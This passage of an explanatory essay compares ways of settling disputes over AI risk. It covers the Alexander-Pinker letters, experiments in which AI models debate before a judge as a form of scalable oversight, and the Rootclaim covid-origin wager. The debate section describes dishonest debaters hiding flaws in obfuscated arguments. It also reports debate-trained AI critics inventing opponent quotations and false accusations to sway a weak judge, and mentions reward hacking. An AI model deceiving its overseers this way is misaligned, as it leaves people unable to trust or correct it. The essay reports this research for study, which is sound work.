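Robbins reports a more promising disagreement. Pinker thinks AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity is a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. Investigators could track this disagreement by counting the power stations, chip factories and robots that AI runs without people being able to overrule it.

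### What each did with past predictions

Alexander and Pinker had argued about the same subject by email in 2022, in a group that included the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. The two sides disagreed about which of these features would last.

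In one of Marcus's examples, someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and the model has to give the total. GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't solve such problems, but GPT-4 could. Alexander had predicted that larger models would solve them, and by his account Pinker had guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023, Pinker noted that the AI of the time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would "improve exponentially". Alexander added a similar forecast from 2019 and said that Pinker was just being stubborn.

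These predictions were checkable, as Pinker thinks bets should be, and they favour Alexander on how quickly AI would improve. But an opponent of Pinker chose them and had no reason to mention his successes. A fair comparison would need a list of both men's forecasts compiled by someone who wasn't trying to embarrass either of them.

Pinker opened his November essay with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander had helped write. He quoted the ending in which AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, then pointed out that the forecasters' most likely year was about six weeks away, though he acknowledged their later medians.

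In the scenario, AI reaches superintelligence in 2027 and the deaths come about three years later, though a reader could easily think that Alexander expected extinction in 2027. Human survival to the end of 2027 therefore won't by itself count against the scenario. Whether anyone has built superintelligence by then is a fairer test of the date, but the result would be little evidence of whether a superintelligence would kill people.

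### Whether numbers make the risk clearer

Pinker cites two of Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, one in five and one in three, and notes that both are higher than the odds of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The higher figure matches Alexander's estimate before the results of the 2022 forecasting tournament led him to lower it. Robbins gives Alexander's current range as 25% to 30% and quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, an episode of his podcast with Pinker as the guest, Shermer (2026) also raises the question of where precise-sounding estimates come from.

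The comparison with Rubio illustrates Pinker's complaint. Traders in a prediction market lose money if they misjudge a nomination, which pushes the price towards a sensible figure, but no such process corrects estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's results also give his complaint some support, since one of the concerned group's median estimates more than halved when the group spent longer on the question.

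*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), published nine days after Alexander's letter, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The survey is good evidence that AI companies did not invent the worry to sell their products. It doesn't answer Pinker's objection, because surveying more people can't show that any of them are good at estimating such a risk.

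Refusing to give a number is also a problem, because readers need at least a rough range to know what follows from Pinker's view. "Preposterous" could mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in a billion. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred might still support expensive precautions, while someone who puts it at one in a billion would probably want none. Alexander's estimate may be little more than a mood, but it shows roughly how worried he is.

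### What the letters did better and worse than a stage

The letters allowed a much more detailed argument. A debater in Toronto had six minutes for an opening statement, enough for about 900 words at an ordinary speaking pace. Quillette, the magazine that published Pinker's November essay, estimated that the essay would take 52 minutes to read. In the letters, Alexander could cite research on animal intelligence and reproduce old statements, both of which readers could check, and Pinker could apologise without appearing to lose.

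Alexander and Pinker also found some agreement, if Robbins is right that both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. That agreement may be shallow, because Robbins also describes Alexander as wanting a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails.

In other ways, the letters were worse than a stage debate. The two men took 64 days to exchange four rounds of argument, counting the first challenge, whereas on stage either could have asked the other to clarify a claim immediately. A stage debate would also have made each man's followers listen to his opponent. Alexander published on his own blog and Pinker in Quillette, so a reader could easily have read only one side. Nobody polled the readers, so we don't know whether the letters changed any minds.

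The exchange was also still a contest, even in writing. Alexander said that after answering Pinker's arguments he would move on to "directly impugning your honor". Robbins's Rand scored it two and a half points to one for Pinker, then complained that the public had little idea what the quarrel was about.

Pinker had better results in private. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Richard Hanania published an email discussion with Pinker about the same questions and reported that talking to him and Robin Hanson had shifted his own views quite a bit. But Hanania had already written an article about diminishing returns to intelligence, so he may have been easy to persuade. He also admitted that he happened to know two of the smartest sceptics before he started looking into the subject.

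The letters were probably a better way to find the truth than the debate Alexander proposed, and both men had to answer for specific statements in them. A moderated conversation that both could edit before publication, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would probably have been better still. A moderator could have asked Pinker which tasks he expects AI to remain unable to do, and asked Alexander what an AI would have to learn by experiment before it could manage without people.

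## Experiments in which AI models debate before a judge

Researchers can test whether debate helps judges find the truth by holding debates on questions whose answers they already know and counting how often judges pick the correct side. A poll of readers couldn't show whether the letters between Alexander and Pinker had brought people closer to the truth, because nobody can yet check which of the two was right about the danger from AI.

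Most of these experiments use AI models as debaters, and they test whether debate could help people supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Developers train AI models partly by having people rate their answers, which stops working when people can't tell good answers from bad ones. Debate could still work then if it helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. The results also bear on whether an ordinary audience can learn the truth from two experts who disagree.

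### Why lying might be a losing strategy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI models to win debates before a human judge. The debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater trained to win should learn to be honest.

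"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought about passports but can assess each point once someone raises it. The debaters don't have to list everything relevant to the choice, because each looks for the weakest point in the other's case.

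Unlike the speakers in Toronto, these debaters can choose which answer to defend, so neither has to argue for one it rates as false, and both may choose the same answer.

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they take. Each extra round of debate lets a judge with limited computing power decide harder questions:

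| Who speaks | What the judge can decide |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Questions the judge can answer alone |
| One adviser, who gives an answer and a proof | Questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check |
| A second adviser, who may object | Questions where an answer is right only if no objection defeats it |
| Both, for many rounds | Questions that depend on long series of moves and replies, such as who wins a game of Go from a given position |

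For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range, and she says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The second count is wrong, so Bob challenges it. Alice splits the three into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the two. She then has to claim that there is a prime from 15 to 16, and finally that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check the sums and notice that 15 is 3 times 5. Even with a billion numbers, Bob would need only about 30 challenges.

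Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each image, identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Like an advocate in a persuasion game, who can hide evidence but not invent it, the liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change them.

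### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges on questions such as physics problems. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. In a debate about counting primes, by contrast, the honest debater, Bob, wins because he always knows which half of Alice's count is false.

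Their simplest illustration uses a huge number that mathematicians can prove isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and that could take an impractical amount of computation. The honest debater faces the same problem if the range is split again.

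Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, but they found a method that works on ordinary questions. The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that the smaller claim is true and supports their answer, then does the same with another claim. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

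Checking a few steps of a long argument hardly helps the judge. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge checks ten at random. The judge finds the flaw 5% of the time. A sound argument always passes and the flawed one passes 95% of the time, so passing has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 in favour of soundness.

The judge can't reject every long argument either, because honest experts sometimes need them. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may rest on concepts they have learned to trust through experience. Yudkowsky had similar difficulty conveying his central idea to Ngo.

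### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

One response is to make the debaters write out their arguments in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol in which the honest side can win with limited computation, but the protocol requires a complete argument that a human could check. Debate then loses its main attraction, that the judge has to look at only a small part of the case.

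*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each smaller claim is and doesn't have to find a flaw. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They break that claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach something the judge can check. Alice gains if she correctly named the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more for a larger error.

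In a simplified case with only one round, Alice makes ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, so hiding the flaw from both of them doesn't help her. If all ten claims were true and she knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time.

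This protection also limits which arguments an honest prover can use. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true but requires all ten claims to be true. Bob can again give each claim 90%, which is only ten points too low. If the errors are independent, the conclusion then has a probability of about 35%, which is 65 points too low. Alice therefore needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, in which small errors about the parts can't have a large effect on the whole. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. As long as fewer than a sixth of all the studies turn out to have critical flaws, most still favour the drug.

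They prove that an honest prover can win with a stable argument whose parts she knows to be true. They also prove that an estimator with computation comparable to a dishonest prover's can keep her from gaining an advantage on average. In July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. The protocol still rejects some true conclusions because it can't distinguish correct fragile arguments from incorrect ones.

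Many arguments about AI risk are fragile in this way, including the chains of conditions that both of the Forecasting Research Institute's groups used. In a chain of five conditions, raising the chance of each from 50% to 60% raises the chance that all five hold from about 3% to about 8%. By this protocol's standard, neither group's chain deserves much weight unless separate lines of evidence support the conclusion.

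### Early results, 2022 to 2024

The first experiments with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one argument for each of two possible answers to a question about a long text, and the arguments didn't improve their accuracy. The same group added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Given only extracts and a few minutes with the text, judges were right about 75% of the time. With the arguments and counter-arguments as well, they were right about 72% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

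In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the text from the judges completely. The debaters, many from New York University's debate team, could read it and reveal short quotations that the software confirmed were genuine. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When the AI model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges did equally well with both formats.

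The human judges' mistakes also differed between debate and consultancy. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, while in 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. More skilful speakers should therefore make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found this pattern with AI speakers. With the most persuasive debaters, human judges answered correctly 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help.

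In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate, consultancy and leaving the judge to answer alone on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. But debate clearly beat leaving the judge to answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, it had a small advantage or none.

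Kenton and colleagues also warn that consultancy is easy to beat, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who does better with debate than with consultancy may only have avoided being misled, so the judge's accuracy before hearing any arguments is a better baseline.

### Claims about covid

A hidden story is a convenient test because judges have no opinion about it beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already had opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about covid and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. The debaters and consultants were copies of the AI model GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. Judges assessed each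 claim before and after three rounds of argument, during which they could ask questions.

| Judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate, largely because a mistaken adviser could talk them out of a correct answer. When these judges started out right and the adviser argued the opposite, they ended up right only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the sceptics. Sceptics may have been more suspicious of a lone adviser. Their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but that difference could be due to chance.

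Judges' confidence also matched the results more closely after debate than after consultancy. One measure is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence in an answer and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so they did slightly better than always answering 50% after debate and worse after consultancy.

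This experiment is weaker evidence about whether debate changes people's broader views. The sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges at the start, so their general opinion of covid had little effect on their judgement of these specific claims. A person could learn the truth about cloth masks and remain just as sceptical about the pandemic.

### A test with 507 people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried to link specific claims more closely to general beliefs. They chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments and selected participants so that about half started with a false belief about the one they would judge. For example, someone who thought supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed would probably also be wrong about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted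 an existing market for them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific question.

The five experiments had 507 participants in total. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The improvement from debate is evidence in its favour, but comparing the two changes exaggerates its advantage over consultancy, because the debate group started ten points lower. If some people in a group below 50% just guess again, the group's accuracy tends to rise, though guessing alone wouldn't take it above 50%. The groups finished about nine points apart, which could be chance with fewer than a hundred or so people in each.

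In another experiment, people watched a debate about one claim and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't reliably better than guessing, but Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

AI judges gained little overall. Among those without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably gained little because they already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had little to tell them. The small model may have been unable to tell good arguments from bad ones.

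When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, to hold a false general belief, its accuracy on the specific questions fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. When the assigned belief was true, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. The debate thus moved judges with opposing beliefs further apart. The models may partly have been playing a role, because they were instructed both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

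### Whether panels do better than single judges

Carro and colleagues also combined judges into panels. The most accurate method was a vote after the debate, weighted by each judge's confidence. With this method, the accuracy of human panels rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. These figures come from regrouping people's answers from the other experiments, not from panels that met and voted.

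In a separate experiment, group discussion did not improve people's accuracy. They were right 63.0% of the time after hearing a debate and 62.2% of the time after then discussing it in small groups. These discussions were between strangers and lasted at most ten minutes, so they are weak evidence about longer efforts such as the Forecasting Research Institute's. They do suggest that bringing people together to talk isn't enough to make their judgments more accurate.

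If three independent judges are each right 57.6% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 61% of the time, but if each is right 41.3% of the time, the vote is right only about 37% of the time. A larger audience is therefore more reliable only if its members are right more often than not, and nobody knows whether that is true of audiences at debates about AI risk.

Discussion among AI judges can suppress a correct minority. When all three judges on a panel were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was right but outnumbered gave in 25.8% of the time, while one who was wrong and outnumbered switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Mixing different models reversed the pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed judges also had different personas,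 so we can't tell which kind of variety helped.

### When the debaters have something to add

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for a condition that predicts when debate will help. A stronger AI model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, and a copy of it, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal.

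Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in those three pairs, but not in the other two, where debate made no difference.

The judges also behaved differently. Where debate helped, they nearly always checked the critic's claims for themselves. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from one of the other pairs and found that the judge had worked through the problem in at least 67% of those reached without a critic, but in at most 31% of those reached with one, when it summarized what the two sides had said instead. With only five pairs, we can't tell whether a critic with an advantage would help a judge that doesn't check claims, or whether a critic with no advantage would help a judge that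 does.

The critic's first statement produced nearly all the benefit, perhaps because these judges could check it immediately, and further rebuttals barely changed the verdicts. This suggests that one good independent criticism may be worth more than the replies that take up much of a live public debate, at least when listeners can check the criticism.

Training experiments suggest that an opponent can still affect what a speaker chooses to say. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to win debates with models trained separately as consultants. In one test, both sets of models used the same format, in which the judge read one speech for each side and neither speaker could reply. Judges were more accurate with the models trained for debate, which had probably learned to avoid claims that the other side's speech would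 undermine.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate training made models less likely to win high marks from an AI judge without doing the task properly. A weakened judge benefited more from extra rounds than a stronger one did. But the critic learned to invent quotations from its opponent or falsely claim that the opponent had misread the question. The weakened judge was easily swayed, even though it could have checked these claims against the opponent's actual words.

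### What carries over to AI risk

These accuracy rates show how much a verdict could be worth if the same rates applied to AI risk. Suppose someone puts the danger at 20%, hasn't seen the debate, and hears that one judge sided with the sceptics. If judges are equally accurate whichever side is right, the person should update like this:

| Experiment | What the debaters had | Judges correct after debate | Likelihood ratio of a verdict | 20% falls to |
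|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A text hidden from the judge, with verified quotations | 84% | 5.3 | 5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Published sources on covid | 70.1% | 2.3 | 10% |
| Carro and colleagues | Greater general knowledge but no special source | 57.6% | 1.4 | 16% |

The experiments differ in many other ways, including how their judges were chosen. Still, verdicts were most reliable when the debaters could show the judge something decisive, which fits the rest of the evidence. On AI risk, nobody has a text that contains the answer. Irving and colleagues noted this limit at the start, writing that two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if the judge never sees it.

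The condition that Elasky and colleagues found is also hard to meet. Experts on AI know more than most audiences about how models work, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy was little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to trust. We have no good evidence that the people who debate AI risk are better than their listeners at judging what will happen by 2100. If they aren't, judges may gain nothing by trusting the debaters over their own reasoning.

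One side may also have an easier case to present, whether or not it is true. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) mentions this as a limitation of its debate experiments, in which more capable AI judges generally did better. For AI risk, the advantage could go either way. Stories about disaster are vivid, but most listeners have also seen many predictions of disaster fail. Experiments that give each debater the correct answer half the time measure judges' average accuracy, not their accuracy on a question where the false answer happens to be more appealing.

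Estimating AI risk also requires combining many uncertain considerations, whereas the debates Irving and colleagues proposed follow one line of argument to a point the judge can check. They suggest that a debater could summarize all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works well if the considerations add up, as in the count of primes, but Irving and colleagues weren't sure it would work otherwise. A judge might correctly decide that a safety test was badly designed and still not know how much to change a risk estimate of 20%.

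They also wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that nobody can know the answer yet. That debater would have to rebut arguments that the question can be answered, because otherwise both sides could avoid every hard question by claiming ignorance. The Toronto audience could vote only for or against the motion, so a speaker who persuaded them that the danger was real but its size unknown had no clear way to win.

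## A judged wager on the origin of covid, and experiments designed by opponents

Some disagreements outside AI have been examined with much more time and evidence. In a debate about the origin of covid, two scientifically trained judges each spent about 100 hours on a question that had years of published evidence. In neuroscience and psychology, rival researchers have designed experiments together and accepted the data. Even so, the losing side in the covid debate kept its opinion, and researchers who agreed about an experiment's results sometimes disagreed about what those results meant.

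### A $100,000 debate

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which tries to answer disputed questions by applying Bayes's rule to each piece of evidence. He offered to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions. If the answer was not going to emerge with time, judges would decide the bet after a debate.

Rootclaim had concluded that covid leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* recounts how Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student, bet against this conclusion and argued that people had caught the virus from animals at the city's Huanan market. Miller had never debated before, and he staked a large part of what he owned. He thought a fair judge would be 80% likely to side with him, so if the two judges decided independently, there was a 4% chance that both would vote against him. The real risk was probably higher, because judges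 who hear the same arguments can make the same mistake.

Wilf and Miller advertised for judges on a forum for readers of Scott Alexander's blog. They chose Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000. Alexander, who wrote the fullest account of the debate, earned $1,000 for holding the stakes.

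Finding acceptable judges can be the hardest part. Wilf and Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of vaccines, had spent a year trying to agree on judges for a different debate. Alexander thinks the covid debate succeeded because the stakes were high enough to justify paying good judges, and because many intelligent people hadn't made up their minds. Judges for a similar debate on AI risk would probably be harder to find, since many people who know enough to judge have already taken a side or work for an AI company.

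The debate had three sessions, which together lasted at least 15 hours. In each, the two sides presented their cases for about an hour and a half and then spent about three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. They shared their slides ten days beforehand so the judges could send written questions and read the answers before the session. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the session on genetics.

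### The evidence and the verdict

Wilf's side started from the fact that the outbreak began in the city with Asia's largest coronavirus laboratory, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2018, scientists there and in North Carolina had proposed giving bat viruses a furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the surface protein that helps a virus infect cells in human airways. The covid virus has such a site, and none of its roughly 1,500 known relatives does.

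Miller started from a different coincidence. The first five confirmed patients were vendors at the Huanan market, and about half of the first forty had some connection to it. Many of the cases inside the market were close to stalls that sold wildlife. Wilf replied that the virus could have spread unnoticed for weeks before it reached the market. Miller answered that cases doubled about every 3.5 days. If the virus had started spreading four weeks earlier, cases would have doubled eight more times, and hospitals would have seen 256 times as many as they did.

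Both judges sided with Miller. Stansifer explained his decision in about 30,000 words and van Treuren in about 10,000. Alexander's estimate of the probability of a lab leak fell from close to 50% to 10%. A prediction market on who would win the debate began at 70% for Wilf's side and also moved towards Miller. But a separate market on the virus's origin fell only from about 70% to 60% for a lab leak, perhaps because most of its traders had not watched the debate, or because they thought Miller had argued well for a false conclusion.

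Wilf respected the judges but thought they were wrong. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had published a revised analysis that gave a lab leak an even higher probability. Rootclaim still lists the probability as 94%.

### Similar evidence, very different likelihood ratios

Alexander collected numerical estimates from both debaters, both judges and Daniel Filan, another viewer, and added his own. The table gives some of them as odds. For example, "500 animals" means Alexander thought the first cases were 500 times more likely to appear at the market if the virus came from animals than if it came from the laboratory.

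| | Starting odds | First cases at the market | New furin site | The site's unusual form | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 80 lab | 2 animals | 20 lab | 4 animals | 533 lab |
| Alexander | 16 lab | 500 animals | 50 lab | 4 animals | 17 animals |
| Filan | 5 lab | 333 animals | 24 lab | 7 animals | 25 animals |
| Van Treuren | 165 lab | 1,000 animals | 25 lab | 59 animals | 285 animals |
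| Stansifer | 128 lab | 2,000 animals | 20 lab | Neutral | 1,302 animals |
| Miller | 4 lab | 4,000 animals | 5 lab | 2,000 animals | About 5 × 10²⁰ animals |

The final odds include evidence that isn't in the table. The starting odds assume that the laboratory was working on a suitable virus, and each person later adjusted separately for the chance that it wasn't.

On that assumption, both judges started out more favourable to a lab leak than Wilf did. All six also agreed that the new furin site was evidence for a lab leak, and five gave it a similar weight. They differed most about the market and the furin site's unusual form. Miller thought no engineer would have chosen that form, while Deigin suggested that researchers might have wanted to imitate nature.

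A different figure for the market alone could have changed several of the conclusions. If van Treuren had accepted Wilf's figure and kept the rest of his own, his probability of a lab leak would have risen from 0.3% to about 64%. Wilf pointed out that the same change would have moved Alexander from 6% to 94%. If Wilf had accepted Stansifer's figure, he would have gone from 99.8% to 35%. So the debate came close to finding a double crux between Wilf and some of the people he failed to persuade. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a shared crux this strong among its participants and did not find one.

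Wilf and Miller didn't dispute that the first confirmed patients worked at the market. To turn this fact into a likelihood ratio, each had to estimate two probabilities:

| Chance that the first known cases appear at the market | If the virus leaked | If it came from animals | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 0.01% | 40% | 4,000 for animals |
| Wilf | At least 1% | Less than 3% | Less than 3 for animals |

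Miller reasoned that a leaked virus could first appear anywhere in Wuhan, and that about one resident in 10,000 worked at the market. To estimate the chance that an animal virus would first appear there, he used the market's share of the city's wildlife shops, 7 out of 17. Wilf thought a crowded market with cold, wet surfaces was a much likelier place than average for an early cluster. He pointed out that when China had almost no covid, several new outbreaks began in seafood markets that had no infected wildlife. He also thought an animal virus could easily have first appeared elsewhere, since many early SARS patients had worked in restaurants or handled food.

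Miller replied that the later outbreaks began with infected frozen food from abroad, and that covid had spread through the Huanan market at its ordinary rate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander added that scientists had been warning about such markets since at least 2004. Wilf answered that frozen food also goes to many places where no outbreak began. The two sides were using different comparisons, and neither was plainly wrong. People who disagree about AI do something similar when one compares it with earlier technologies and the other compares it with humans arriving on a new continent.

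Miller's final odds aren't his real opinion. During the debate, Wilf mentioned odds of 700 million to one for a lab leak, to show what the evidence would imply without any allowance for human error. Miller mocked this with a slide that multiplied about twenty small probabilities to get odds of more than 10²⁵ to one against a lab leak. Alexander at first presented Miller's extreme figures next to Wilf's cautious ones, and later apologized for making Miller look unreasonable.

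Without Miller, the highest and lowest final odds still differ by a factor of almost 700,000. The odds given by the two judges and two viewers differ by a factor of up to 77, but this hardly matters, since all four put a lab leak below 6%. Closer to even odds, the same factor could have meant that one person put it at 10% and another at about 90%.

### Rootclaim's objections and the replies

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, argued that the judges had punished him for being careful. He had avoided extreme likelihood ratios because any argument might contain a mistake. For example, he said he could have claimed a one-in-a-million chance that the furin site evolved naturally, but he used one in 20. Miller claimed one in 10,000 for the market evidence. Taken literally, these two figures together favour an animal origin by 500 to 1. With Wilf's one-in-a-million figure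 instead, they would favour a laboratory origin by 100 to 1. Wilf thought that when the judges couldn't tell who was right, they settled on "some average" of the two sides.

Stansifer's figures don't fit this explanation well. On the unusual form of the furin site, Miller claimed a ratio of 2,000 and Wilf conceded 4, but Stansifer treated the evidence as neutral, which is outside the debaters' range. Van Treuren's 59 lies between their figures. However, both judges denied that their verdicts rested on the calculations. Stansifer doubted that the method was appropriate here, and included a calculation only because he had criticized Rootclaim's at length. Van Treuren had also reasoned intuitively, and was relieved to get the same answer.

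Alexander accepted that people should rarely be as confident as 10,000 to one in a messy subject, but he warned that this caution can go too far. If someone listed 100 reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow and, out of humility, gave each a 1% chance, they would be only about 37% confident of a sunrise. Nobody had a rule for how much to adjust each number, so the calculation still depended on judgement.

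Wilf also suspected that strong evidence on both sides was a sign of error. If one fact favours the laboratory by 10,000 to one and another favours animals by the same amount, then something very improbable has happened whichever explanation is true. It is more likely that somebody has miscalculated. The warning seems right, and Alexander reduced some of his figures because of it, but it gives no way to identify which of the two figures is wrong.

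Wilf also complained about the format. Miller seemed to remember every detail of every study, and usually had slides ready for any challenge. Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the origin of covid than anyone else in the world. He wanted future debates to be mostly in writing, with the judges commenting along the way so that he could correct misunderstandings early. Alexander sympathized but doubted that a different format would have changed the result. He thought Miller's evidence had held up under questioning and Wilf's had not.

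Rootclaim now blames its defeat on its mistakes in structuring the debate. Under its new default rules, the two sides spend about a month answering each other in a shared document. The length limit falls by 30% with each new contribution, so neither side can win by flooding the document. A live session follows, in which neither side may introduce new evidence without permission. These changes should make quick thinking less important. But the rules also tell judges not to check sources themselves, and make each side responsible for catching the other's errors. This gives up one of the main advantages of a written debate, which is that judges have time to check sources, and a false claim could survive if the opponent misses it.

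Alexander suggested that Wilf could test Rootclaim's method by training five people in it and seeing whether they independently reached similar answers to hard questions. This would be a better test than a debate, which also tests the skill of the person defending the method, and it would be informative even on questions that nobody can yet settle.

Nobody can yet check the verdict on covid either. Superforecasters who studied the question around the same time put the probability of an animal origin at 75%, but their estimate isn't independent support because the debate was one of the sources they found most interesting. The evidence is still in dispute. Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, argues that people probably caught the virus earlier and somewhere other than the market.

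Even so, the debaters could estimate how often laboratories leak, compare the virus with its relatives, and look at where patients fell ill. They even roughly agreed on the chance that a natural coronavirus pandemic would begin in Wuhan, which Wilf put at 1.5% and Miller at 3%. Debaters on AI risk have no comparable record of past cases.

### Testing two theories of consciousness

Adversarial collaborators can produce new evidence when existing evidence doesn't settle their disagreement. One of the largest such projects tested two theories of what happens in the brain when a person consciously sees something. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays an important role. Integrated information theory explains consciousness by how strongly the parts of a system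 affect one another, and its supporters expect the essential activity to be further back.

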